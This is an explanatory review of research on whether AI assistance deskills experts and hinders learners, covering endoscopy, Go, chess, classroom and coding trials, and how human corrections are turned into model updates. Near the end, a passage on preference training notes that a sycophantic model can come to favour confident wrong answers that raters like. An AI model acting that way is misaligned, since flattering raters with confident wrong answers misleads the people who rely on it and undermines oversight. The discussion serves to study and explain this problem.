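Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues explain their own result similarly, suggesting that relying on AI left the doctors less motivated and less focused when they had to work without it. The difference matters to a hospital because a reminder might be enough to restore a habit, while a lost skill takes retraining.

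Some experiments show that AI can reduce effort. Budzyń and colleagues cite one in which endoscopists' eyes moved over less of the screen when they had AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The kidney specialists in the GPT-5 trial also gave worse first answers than colleagues without AI, perhaps because they knew a suggestion was coming. But the Polish endoscopists knew that no help was coming on days when the AI was off, so reduced effort can explain their results only if they had got into the habit of searching less carefully on days with AI.

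Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, offer a more favourable interpretation, skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and focus more on the rest. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden areas of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They see this as dangerous only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is plausible, but the Polish data don't show that the endoscopists got better at anything else.

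One way to separate habit from lost skill is to remove the AI permanently and keep measuring performance. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did this at three Norwegian clinics in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each endoscopist aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before getting AI, 100 with it and 100 after losing it. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Compared with before AI, three of the six had higher detection rates afterwards and three had lower rates.

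Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish endoscopists' unaided results fell while they were still using AI on other days. That would fit a change of habit. However, the Norwegian result is too imprecise to rule out deskilling. Its interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a loss almost as large as the Polish one is still possible. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would miss any decline in finding them.

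Another problem is that the AI didn't improve the experienced endoscopists' results even while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been averse to using it. People who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. A better test would involve experts who clearly benefit from AI and use it for years before losing access to it.

### No decline over three years in Japan

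*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. Okumura and colleagues matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, which left 2,356 in each group. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part.

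Okumura and colleagues classed endoscopists as high detectors if they had found adenomas in at least 25% of procedures before the AI arrived, and as low detectors otherwise. They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total of successes and failures whose slope changes when there is a lasting change in performance. Both groups improved when they used AI. High detectors also kept improving without it, while low detectors showed no significant change.

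This conflicts with the Polish result, and two obvious explanations don't resolve the conflict. Pedersen and colleagues' point about testing people while they are still using AI doesn't explain it, because the Japanese endoscopists also worked both with and without AI throughout the study. Inexperience doesn't explain it either. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the Japanese study, says the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 in Poland were highly experienced.

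The Japanese and Polish results conflict more when baseline skill is considered. In Japan the stronger endoscopists gained most, while in Poland the two centres with the highest detection rates lost most. Both centres started above 25%, the threshold for a high detector in Japan. Regression to the mean could have exaggerated the fall at these centres, but it should have pulled the Japanese high detectors down too, and they improved. It may also have raised the low detectors' results, in which case their flat curve could hide a small loss.

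The length of the studies may explain more. Endoscopists might do worse for a few months while they adjust and then recover, which would fit both results. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, people can also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. If an endoscopist would have gone from 30% to 36% through ordinary practice but reached only 33% because of AI, the Japanese study would show only the improvement, since it had no comparable group that never used AI. The study shows that performance didn't collapse over three years of part-time AI use, but it doesn't rule out that AI did some harm.

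The study also warrants caution because the research team included developers of the AI system, according to the editorial. And because the AI was in only half the rooms, the endoscopists kept getting regular practice without it. People who use AI for every case might fare worse.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raise a different objection, suggesting that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. They point out that high-grade adenomas and invasive cancers made up a larger share of the findings in the rooms without AI. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) gives the shares as 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it for high-grade adenomas, and 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it for cancers.

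The first difference looks much smaller in the counts, which the reply also gives. Endoscopists found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, in groups of equal size. These counts fit the percentages only if the percentages are shares of all growths found, not of patients. Since endoscopists found more small growths with AI, high-grade adenomas became a smaller share of the total.

The gap in cancers is larger, at 31 without AI and 16 with it. The reply argues that cancers averaging 20.6 mm across are too big for AI to make much difference, so the groups probably differed in ways the matching missed. That explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the study, because groups that differed in cancers may have differed in adenomas too.

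### What the veterans' hospitals can show

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. It compared 42 randomly selected facilities that received AI devices with 97 that did not.

| Facilities | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Received AI | 50.7% | 54.9% |
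| Did not receive AI | 51.8% | 51.1% |

Detection rose by 4.2 points where AI was available and fell by 0.7 points elsewhere, and strong and weak endoscopists benefited about equally.

The Polish study raised the question of whether earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, since a trial in which the same endoscopists work with and without AI will do so if using it makes them worse without it. Someone who saw only the Polish results from after AI was introduced would conclude that it raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, although the rate had been 28.4% before. The veterans' study helps with this question because its control hospitals had none of the study's devices, so deskilling from those devices can't explain their lower rate.

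The study provides much less evidence about unaided skill, because nobody recorded which procedures used the AI. If endoscopists used it 80% of the time, the overall rate of 54.9% would be consistent with an unaided rate unchanged at 50.7% and an assisted rate of 56.0%. It would be equally consistent with an unaided rate that had fallen six points to 44.7% and an assisted rate of 57.5%. Dominitz and colleagues therefore say the effect on skill remains undetermined.

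*AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News) reports a survey of 124 of the endoscopists. About three quarters said they used the devices in more than 80% of screening and surveillance procedures, and a quarter worried about relying on them too much. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an editorial warning that AI could hide a lack of skill until someone removes the AI. The veterans' health system has since decided to buy devices for all its facilities, which will leave no hospitals without them for comparison. The system could still switch the devices off on randomly chosen days and measure the results.

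### Why professional Go players improved

The clearest evidence that experts can learn from AI comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and strong programs became available to players soon after. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021.

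They used another superhuman program, KataGo, to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the program's own preferred move. The score for a human move was

quality = 100 − (win rate of the AI's move − win rate of the human's move)

If the AI's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the player's move scores 97. The average quality of moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. In Shin and colleagues' model, ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points. Even small gains per move can add up, because the analysis covers the first 60 moves of a game, 30 by each player.

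Players also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, the move that first made a game different from all previous games was about 0.6 points worse than other moves, compared with only about 0.1 points afterwards.

Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the AI's moves, so Shin and colleagues examined moves where memory would help little. About 60% of human moves differed from the AI's choice, and these also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also replied better after an opponent departed from the AI's preferred line. Memorisation therefore can't be the whole explanation. Using KataGo to score moves does favour those that resemble an AI's, but this matters less in Go than in other fields, because Go programs beat the best humans.

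Choi, Kang and colleagues' *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* separately analysed 749,190 moves and found that professional Go players made fewer and smaller errors after a strong AI program became public. Players improved most early in the game, when uncertainty is greatest. An October 2023 version reports greater gains among younger players and in countries with more exposure to AI. The difference between countries strengthens the case that AI caused the improvement, because a general change in professional Go would not obviously favour players with better access to AI.

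Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *The dual edges of AI* that AI advanced knowledge in Go but reduced diversity. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' finding about novelty if players abandoned old sequences sooner but then converged on similar new ideas.

Go professionals had better conditions for learning than people who review an AI's work. They studied with the AI between games and competed without it, so they kept practising the whole skill. They could also try any move and immediately see how much it changed the chance of winning. A doctor who approves an AI's diagnosis may never form their own to compare with it, and may never learn whether the AI was right. The Go results show that experienced people can learn from a stronger AI, but not that they will learn by checking its answers.

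### Accountants after their software was withdrawn

The case closest to long-term reliance on AI involves older software. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied accountants whose employer withdrew a system that had automated part of their work. The accountants had used the system, which was not AI, for more than a decade, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). When it was withdrawn, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

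Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this latent deskilling, because the loss may not be obvious while the system works. Their later paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), describes how it can develop. As people rely more on automation, they and their organisation become complacent. Staff then pay less attention to the system, do less to maintain their own competence, and assess its output less carefully. Workers and managers can both fail to notice the resulting loss of skill.

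This study covers only one company, so it can't show how common such losses are. Some staff may also have joined during the decade and never learned the tasks, which would be never-skilling. Still, the study spans a far longer period than the Polish study, and the loss appeared in ordinary work. It also bears more directly on oversight than the colonoscopy studies, because reviewers have to assess the system's output. The pattern resembles Anthropic's paradox of supervision, in which relying on a system weakens the skills needed to check it.

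Comparable evidence from other professions is scarce. In a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez found direct evidence about skill after exposure to AI only in the Polish study. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite 2016 research linking pilots' heavy use of automation to weaker manual flying, but it concerns autopilots, not modern AI. A recent randomised trial of programmers measured what they learned from a new task, so it doesn't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. To find out, researchers would have to test the same programmers without AI, both before they adopt it and after years of use, and separately test how many errors they catch in AI-written code.

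## What working with AI does to people still learning

The worry for learners is never-skilling, which means failing to develop a skill in the first place because they rely on AI. Several randomised experiments have compared people who learned with AI to people who learned without it. In most of them, people who could get full answers on request did worse on a later test than people without AI, while hints and explanations did little measurable harm. Nearly all the participants used AI to help with a task rather than reviewing work that the AI had finished.

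### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them wrote Python every week, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio. They were experienced in their field but new to one part of it, like the senior doctors Greengrass describes who meet an unfamiliar disease.

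Half the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. Then, without AI, they took a quiz on debugging (finding and diagnosing errors), reading code and understanding Trio's concepts. Shen and Tamkin regard these as the skills people need to supervise AI-written code.

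In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the group that used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) People without AI scored higher at every level of coding experience. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. However, four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

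The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Engineer's Codex reports that this was likely because the median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median programmer with AI ran into only one. People without AI had to work out each error for themselves.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
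|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

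People who used the assistant to understand Trio did about as well as people who had no assistant. Those who had it deal with their bugs did worst and took longest. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so the more curious or more able ones may have chosen the better ways. The pattern in the last row is the closest to oversight, because those programmers studied code that the AI had already written. Only two people worked this way, so their 86% is not strong evidence that people learn by reviewing.

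Participants took the quiz minutes after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap lasts. Anthropic expects a greater loss of learning with coding agents, which do more of the work than a chat assistant, but this trial didn't include any. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells such agents, but the result runs against the company's commercial interest.

### Giving up sooner after fifteen minutes

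In April 2026, Liu, Christian and colleagues reported three randomised experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In each, the researchers removed an AI assistant without warning. For the first experiment, they recruited 354 people online and gave them 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". Everyone did the last three problems alone.

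Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying. The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table gives the results on the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
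|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. To remove people who couldn't do fractions at all, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with GPT-5 could solve three by copying its answers. Exclusions, including those for inattention, removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more of its weak members. In the repeat, with 667 recruits, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test given before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved fell to six points, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

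Giving up explains only part of the harm. In each experiment, extra skipping equals about half the gap in problems solved (9 of 17 points, 3 of 6, and 7 of 13). Even if people would have solved all the extra problems they skipped, the rest of the gap must come from wrong answers on problems they tried.

In the repeat, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The 12% who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%, which is 12 points more than people who never had it. Both of these groups had done all the practice problems by themselves, so the difference between them must have come largely from differences between the people in them. Such differences may also explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people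 who asked for hints, although an easy test beforehand had found no significant differences between the groups.

Adults don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes, so the change may be in effort more than skill, as with the Polish endoscopists. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and more laborious, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. The effect could wear off within an hour or build up over years of use, and an immediate test can't show which.

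### When help costs something

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, August 2026) tested a weaker kind of help. The study analysed data from 124 people who solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in the one order that satisfied five rules. Participants worked for about 8 minutes without AI, then for 20 minutes in which some of them could ask it for help, then for another short stretch without it. Each request revealed the correct place of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point.

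| Group | Objects placed correctly per minute: improvement from first to last stage | Time per puzzle in last stage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive help | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap help | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

The order is what one would expect if help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference in improvement between the cheap-help group and the group without AI passes only a lenient statistical test, which accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm and looks for a difference in one direction. The three groups were equally accurate at the end, and the clearest difference was that people who had received cheap help took longer.

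Wu and colleagues also measured how much of their time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help. People who worked alone for longer improved more, but the number of requests did not predict improvement after adjusting for initial ability. An extra minute alone, out of 20, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last stage. The study did not assign people to work alone for longer, so this result too may reflect differences between the people who did and those who didn't. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier puzzle study by the same group, found that heavy users of AI fell behind comparable people, while light users kept up with them.

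Judging trainees by their assisted work may be misleading. When Wu and colleagues predicted people's final performance from how they did in the middle stage, the predictions were too high for those who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't.

### A plain chatbot and a guided tutor in school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran the largest randomised experiment on learners, with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The study appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions for about fifty classes, covering some 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely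 resembled a practice problem.

Classes differed only in the practice period. Some had only textbooks and notes, some also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, much like ChatGPT, and others had a tutor built on the same model. The tutor was instructed to give hints without giving away the answer, and its instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem.

| What students had during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
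|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

These scores come from adding the estimated effects to the average for students without AI. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, in relative terms. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not change exam scores. Its safeguards prevented the harm, but students who used it learned no more from their hour of practice than students with a textbook.

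The students misjudged how the AI affected their learning. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought it had improved their exam performance. Students who don't notice that they have learned less have little reason to change how they use the AI.

AI hints can help people learn more than they would without help. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people studying algebra or statistics to get hints from ChatGPT, hints written by a human tutor, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group with no help, but its gains didn't differ significantly from the tutor group's.

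### Chess players who could ask for the move

Two of the researchers from the Turkish school experiment, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, ran a longer one with Stefanos Poulidis. Their project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, reports that more than 200 chess-club students trained on an app for 12 weeks. When a position contained an especially good move, the app told the student so without revealing it. After the student moved, the app either confirmed the choice or showed the better move and explained it. Students in only one of the two randomly chosen groups had a button that showed them the best move whenever they liked.

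Students without the tip button improved by 64%, and students with it by 30%. The difference was concentrated in positions that were hard for the student but within reach. Students with the button also played fewer training games, so less practice may explain some of the difference. They pressed it more over the weeks, although they recognised the danger of relying on it too much. Glessmer (2026) reports that 40% of them chose no tips at all when asked what training they would want in future.

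Both groups had AI, so the 64% doesn't measure how much the alerts helped. Glessmer notes that both groups learned more than students outside the study, but those students also lacked the app's games and quizzes and weren't randomly assigned. The firm result is that adding answers on demand to an already useful tool cut learning by more than half.

Chess players can also use AI after a game. On the website Lichess, a player can have a program grade every move of a finished game and show better alternatives. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied this feature using data on 52,000 players and about 400,000 of their games against bots. Here the AI reviews the person's work, the reverse of human oversight, but this kind of feedback ought to help players learn.

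The current version of *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* finds that feedback on won or lost games has no effect on later play once Riedl and Bogert allow for players' motivation. Without that adjustment, each analysed loss is associated with a rise of 0.05 points in later accuracy, and each analysed win with a fall of 0.05, on a scale where the average is 88 out of 100. The first version concluded that feedback on losses improves later play and feedback on wins makes it worse, which would have been a useful lesson because players analysed 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses.

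The researchers reason that keen players both study their losses and improve for other reasons. To separate the two, they use factors that affect whether someone uses the AI analysis feature but not how keen they are. These are whether the player has discovered the feature yet and how many games other people analysed that day, which falls when the site has technical trouble. This correction is open to doubt, since keen players may discover the feature sooner. The estimate of zero effect is therefore less certain than the warning that players who review their losses with an AI do improve, but might have improved just as much by other means, such as a book of puzzles.

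That also weakens the evidence from Go a little, because the research on professional players had no data on which of them used the programs, as Riedl and Bogert point out.

### Why a supplied answer teaches less

One of the problems in the fractions experiments was (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A learner working alone has to remember that fractions need a common denominator before subtraction, turn 1/2 into 4/8, get 3/8, and multiply to reach 5/16. This remembering, which psychologists call "retrieval", generally strengthens a memory more than rereading the rule. Someone who has forgotten the rule might subtract the tops and bottoms separately, get 6/6, and answer 5/6. When they see that the answer is 5/16, they learn that their method was wrong, and perhaps why. A learner who types "answer?" to an AI gets 5/16 without searching for a method, recalling one, or making a mistake that someone could correct.

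Several of the experimental results fit this account. People who spent longer on the logic puzzles before asking for help improved more, and programmers who had to fix their own errors were better at debugging. In chess, the button did the most harm in positions that students could have solved themselves. When a position is far too hard for the student, effort achieves little, so revealing the move does less harm. It also makes sense that hints are safer than answers, because a hint leaves the learner with something to do.

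But effort can't be the whole explanation. Lira, Rogers and colleagues found in *Coach not crutch* that people who practised writing cover letters with AI improved more than people who got feedback from experienced human editors. In a further experiment, people who only saw an AI-written letter, without practising, put in less effort but then wrote as well as people who had practised with the AI.

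A cover letter may be a special case because the finished product shows how to make another one. The reader can see how it opens and how it connects the applicant to the job, and can copy the approach. An answer like 5/16 doesn't show how it was reached. This difference can't fully reconcile the results, though, because working code also shows its method, and the programmers who pasted it in without asking questions still scored 39%. Perhaps people learn from an answer when they study it, and those who want to finish quickly don't study it. Participants in the programming trial were told to hurry.

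Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output even if one practised with the AI's help and the other let it replace practice. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025, and matched them to the entry lists of two international competitions where supervisors enforce a ban on AI. The patterns are consistent with the competitions' qualifying rounds admitting the first kind of programmer and excluding the second, though the study is observational. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skill formation across the whole population, because records of AI use show what people produce with it but not what they could do alone.

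### Whether finding the AI's errors teaches more

None of this shows whether trainees would learn by overseeing an AI. Reviewing could in principle restore the practice they lose when the AI supplies the answer. To judge whether 5/16 is right, a careful reviewer has to recall the method and work through it, and if the answer is wrong, they can try to explain why. But a reviewer can also glance at 5/16 and approve it without doing any of this. The claim that people learn from the errors they catch depends on how often they review carefully, and on whether beginners know enough to do so.

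There is very little direct evidence. None of the experiments above gave some learners flawed AI work to correct and others the right answers, then tested both groups on their own. The closest evidence arose by accident in the Turkish school experiment. When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chatbot to answer each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Some problems drew far more errors than others, so the researchers could check whether students learned more or less from the problems the chatbot tended to get wrong.

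The chatbot's errors lowered practice scores substantially. In Bastani and colleagues' model, a chatbot that never erred would raise practice scores by 36 points compared with no AI, while one whose logic was always wrong would lower them by about 9. Many students evidently accepted its answers. The faulty logic made little difference in the exam, however. Students with the chatbot scored about 3 points lower on problems whose practice version it always got wrong than on those it always got right, with an uncertainty range from about 11 points lower to 5 points higher. Wrong arithmetic may have lowered exam scores more, by about 10 points, but that estimate is less certain.

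Bastani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot hurt students mainly by doing their work rather than by misleading them. The result is also discouraging for oversight, because students met many AI errors and there is no sign that they learned from them. There was no strong sign of mis-skilling either, at least from errors of logic. But the students were there to solve problems and had not been asked to look for the chatbot's mistakes, so the result is only weak evidence about learners who know they should.

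The debugging results from the programming trial look more promising, since people who dealt with more errors became better at diagnosing them. However, those were mostly the programmers' own errors, and a crash is easier to notice than a slightly wrong total from AI-written code that runs smoothly. The programmers also knew what they had been trying to do when the error appeared, whereas a reviewer first has to work out the intention behind someone else's code.

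Teachers have long used a related exercise, in which students have to find and explain a deliberate mistake in a worked solution. Research suggests that this can help students learn, mainly when they already know the basics or when the teacher points to the faulty step. This is some evidence that people can learn from errors they didn't make. But the exercise provides much better conditions for learning than most review work, because students know there is a mistake, the teacher has picked one worth learning from, and somebody tells them afterwards whether they found it.

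A proper test would randomly assign beginners to do a task alone, receive correct AI answers, or review AI answers, some of them wrong. Half the reviewers would find out afterwards which answers were wrong. A week later, everyone would do the task without AI and check new AI work for errors. The two final tests could easily give different results, because a beginner might learn to recognise an AI's typical mistakes without being able to do the task.

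## Whether human corrections make AI systems better

Reviewers' corrections can improve a deployed AI model only if someone uses them to produce a new version. Supporters of oversight also expect this improvement, however much the reviewers themselves learn. When a physician fixes a wrong dose in an AI-drafted reply, the fix protects that patient, but the model can produce the same wrong dose the next morning if no one has used the edit to update it.

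### From an override to a new model

Suppose a draft tells a patient to take a tablet twice a day, and the physician changes it to once a day. For that edit to improve the model, roughly the following has to happen:

1. The software saves the patient's message, the draft and the physician's version together. If it keeps only the reply that went out, nobody can tell later that there was a correction.
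2. Someone separates the change of dose from the other edits. The physician may also have rewritten the greeting, which doesn't mean the greeting was wrong.
3. Someone confirms that once a day is right. The message and the confirmed answer then form a training example, and engineers call the answer its label.
4. Engineers add the example to the training data, along with many older ones, and retrain the model.
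5. They test the new model on cases it didn't train on, using answers from people who never saw the AI's drafts.
6. If the new model does better, they put it into use and keep the old one in case they have to go back.

This path may start with few corrections. If 100 of a week's 1,000 drafts are wrong and physicians catch a third of the errors, as in Biro and colleagues' test, they supply about 33 corrections. Some of those will be mistaken or unclear, and the rest may concern 20 different problems, with only one or two examples of each. A single example seldom changes a large model noticeably.

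Engineers have built systems for narrow tasks that use people's labels or feedback to train models. *Enabling Digital Health by Automatic Classification of Short Messages* (2016) describes one in which UNICEF experts sorted text messages into categories. A label counted only if two of three people agreed on it. The model was trained on 80% of the labelled messages and tested on the other 20%. The experts kept labelling until the accuracy was acceptable, and could label more messages if it later fell. According to *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021), Karmakharm and colleagues similarly used journalists' feedback to retrain a system that classifies rumours on social media.

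In hospitals, the correct answers needed to check an AI are often hard to extract from written reports. *A Multisite, Report-Based, Centralized Infrastructure for Feedback and Monitoring of Radiology AI/ML* (2020) proposed collecting labels from radiologists' routine reports, so that if an AI's accuracy fell at one hospital, the others could be alerted.

Researchers often neglect the last steps. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found that they rarely specify how to validate an update, put it into use or withdraw it. Without a test like the one in step 5, an organisation can't tell whether its reviewers' corrections helped.

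Some systems store the edits for the AI to consult later instead of retraining it. Moghaddam and Alipour include work on AI agents that learn a user's preferences from edits over several sessions. This approach suits matters of taste, such as how formal a letter should be, but it is riskier for facts because the AI will keep reusing one user's mistaken edit.

### Labels, interventions and preferences

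Reviewers' time is limited, so engineers often let the model choose which cases people label. This is active learning. In a common version, people receive the cases where the model is least certain. If p is the model's estimated probability that the answer is yes, its uncertainty is the entropy

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H is highest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5, and only 0.06 when p is 0.99. When the model is already 99% sure of an answer, the label will usually match it, so labels for uncertain cases tend to improve the model more.

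Like routing by confidence, this misses the errors a model makes with high confidence. The uncertain cases may also be hard for people, who may then label them wrongly. Adding a random sample of confident cases takes little extra effort and can find some of the confident errors.

Labellers often start from the AI's answer, too. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a system for finding signs of diabetic eye disease, in which clinicians always begin with boxes that the AI has drawn on the image. They may accept a wrong box that the AI was confident about, so the system makes boxes easy to delete and requires two clinicians to review flagged images. The paper leaves measuring how often clinicians confirm wrong boxes to future work, and without that figure it is hard to know how good the labels are.

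Learning from interventions suits systems that take a series of actions, such as a program that drives a car. Recordings of good drivers contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb, so a program that only imitates them is in an unfamiliar situation after a small mistake and is likely to make another. If it makes errors at a rate of ε per step in familiar situations, it can make up to about εT² errors over T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to about 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if one mistake never led to another.

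In 2011, Stéphane Ross and colleagues published a method to deal with this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The program drives, and an expert labels the situations it encounters with the action they would have taken. Engineers add those labels to all the earlier data, retrain the program and repeat the process. If mistakes are easy to recover from, total errors then grow roughly in proportion to T instead of T².

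Labelling every step is tedious, so in later variants such as HG-DAgger, a person watches and takes over when something looks wrong. The program trains on the person's actions until they hand back control. This is the switch form of oversight, with corrections as a by-product. But when the person doesn't step in, they may approve of what the program is doing or may not have noticed a problem. A method that counts every period without intervention as approval will also learn from the errors the person missed.

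Interventions can also be hard to interpret. Moghaddam and Alipour imagine a factory worker who repeatedly waves a delivery robot aside, and they read this as a preference about pacing. The gesture could equally mean that the robot had brought the wrong parts. In their example, engineers run each new policy alongside the live one before activating it, and can revoke it afterwards.

For open-ended text there is often no single right answer, so people compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to train a preference model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual formula is

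P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as likely as possible, by minimising −ln P for the answer they chose. This penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so an unexpected choice moves the scores more.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such scores change a language model. The model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. A preference model can rate any number of new responses, so one person's choice can affect many cases besides the one it came from. But the formula doesn't measure truth, so if people tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets the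 higher score.

### What experts and models gained together

None of these methods requires the person to learn anything, but researchers have long hoped to find ways for the person and the model to learn together. *HAMLET* (2018) describes an early method that starts with poor labels and alternates between retraining a model and using the model's feedback to improve the labels. In the process, the expert learns from past mistakes and labels more consistently. Consistency is a weak measure of skill, though, because an expert who adopts the model's mistakes also becomes more consistent.

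Te'eni and colleagues built Fusion, a system for sorting forum messages, for *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* and ran two experiments that tracked both human and machine learning over eight cycles. Zagalsky, Te'eni and colleagues had found in *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that experts using Fusion could clearly improve the model's classification over time.

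In a later study by the same group, *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues, 2025), two cybersecurity experts used such software to classify 6,651 messages from a hackers' forum, with the aim of telling professional hackers from amateurs. Detection became more accurate over time. The experts' understanding also improved, judging by their concept maps, which are diagrams of how they thought about hackers' capabilities, intentions and behaviour.

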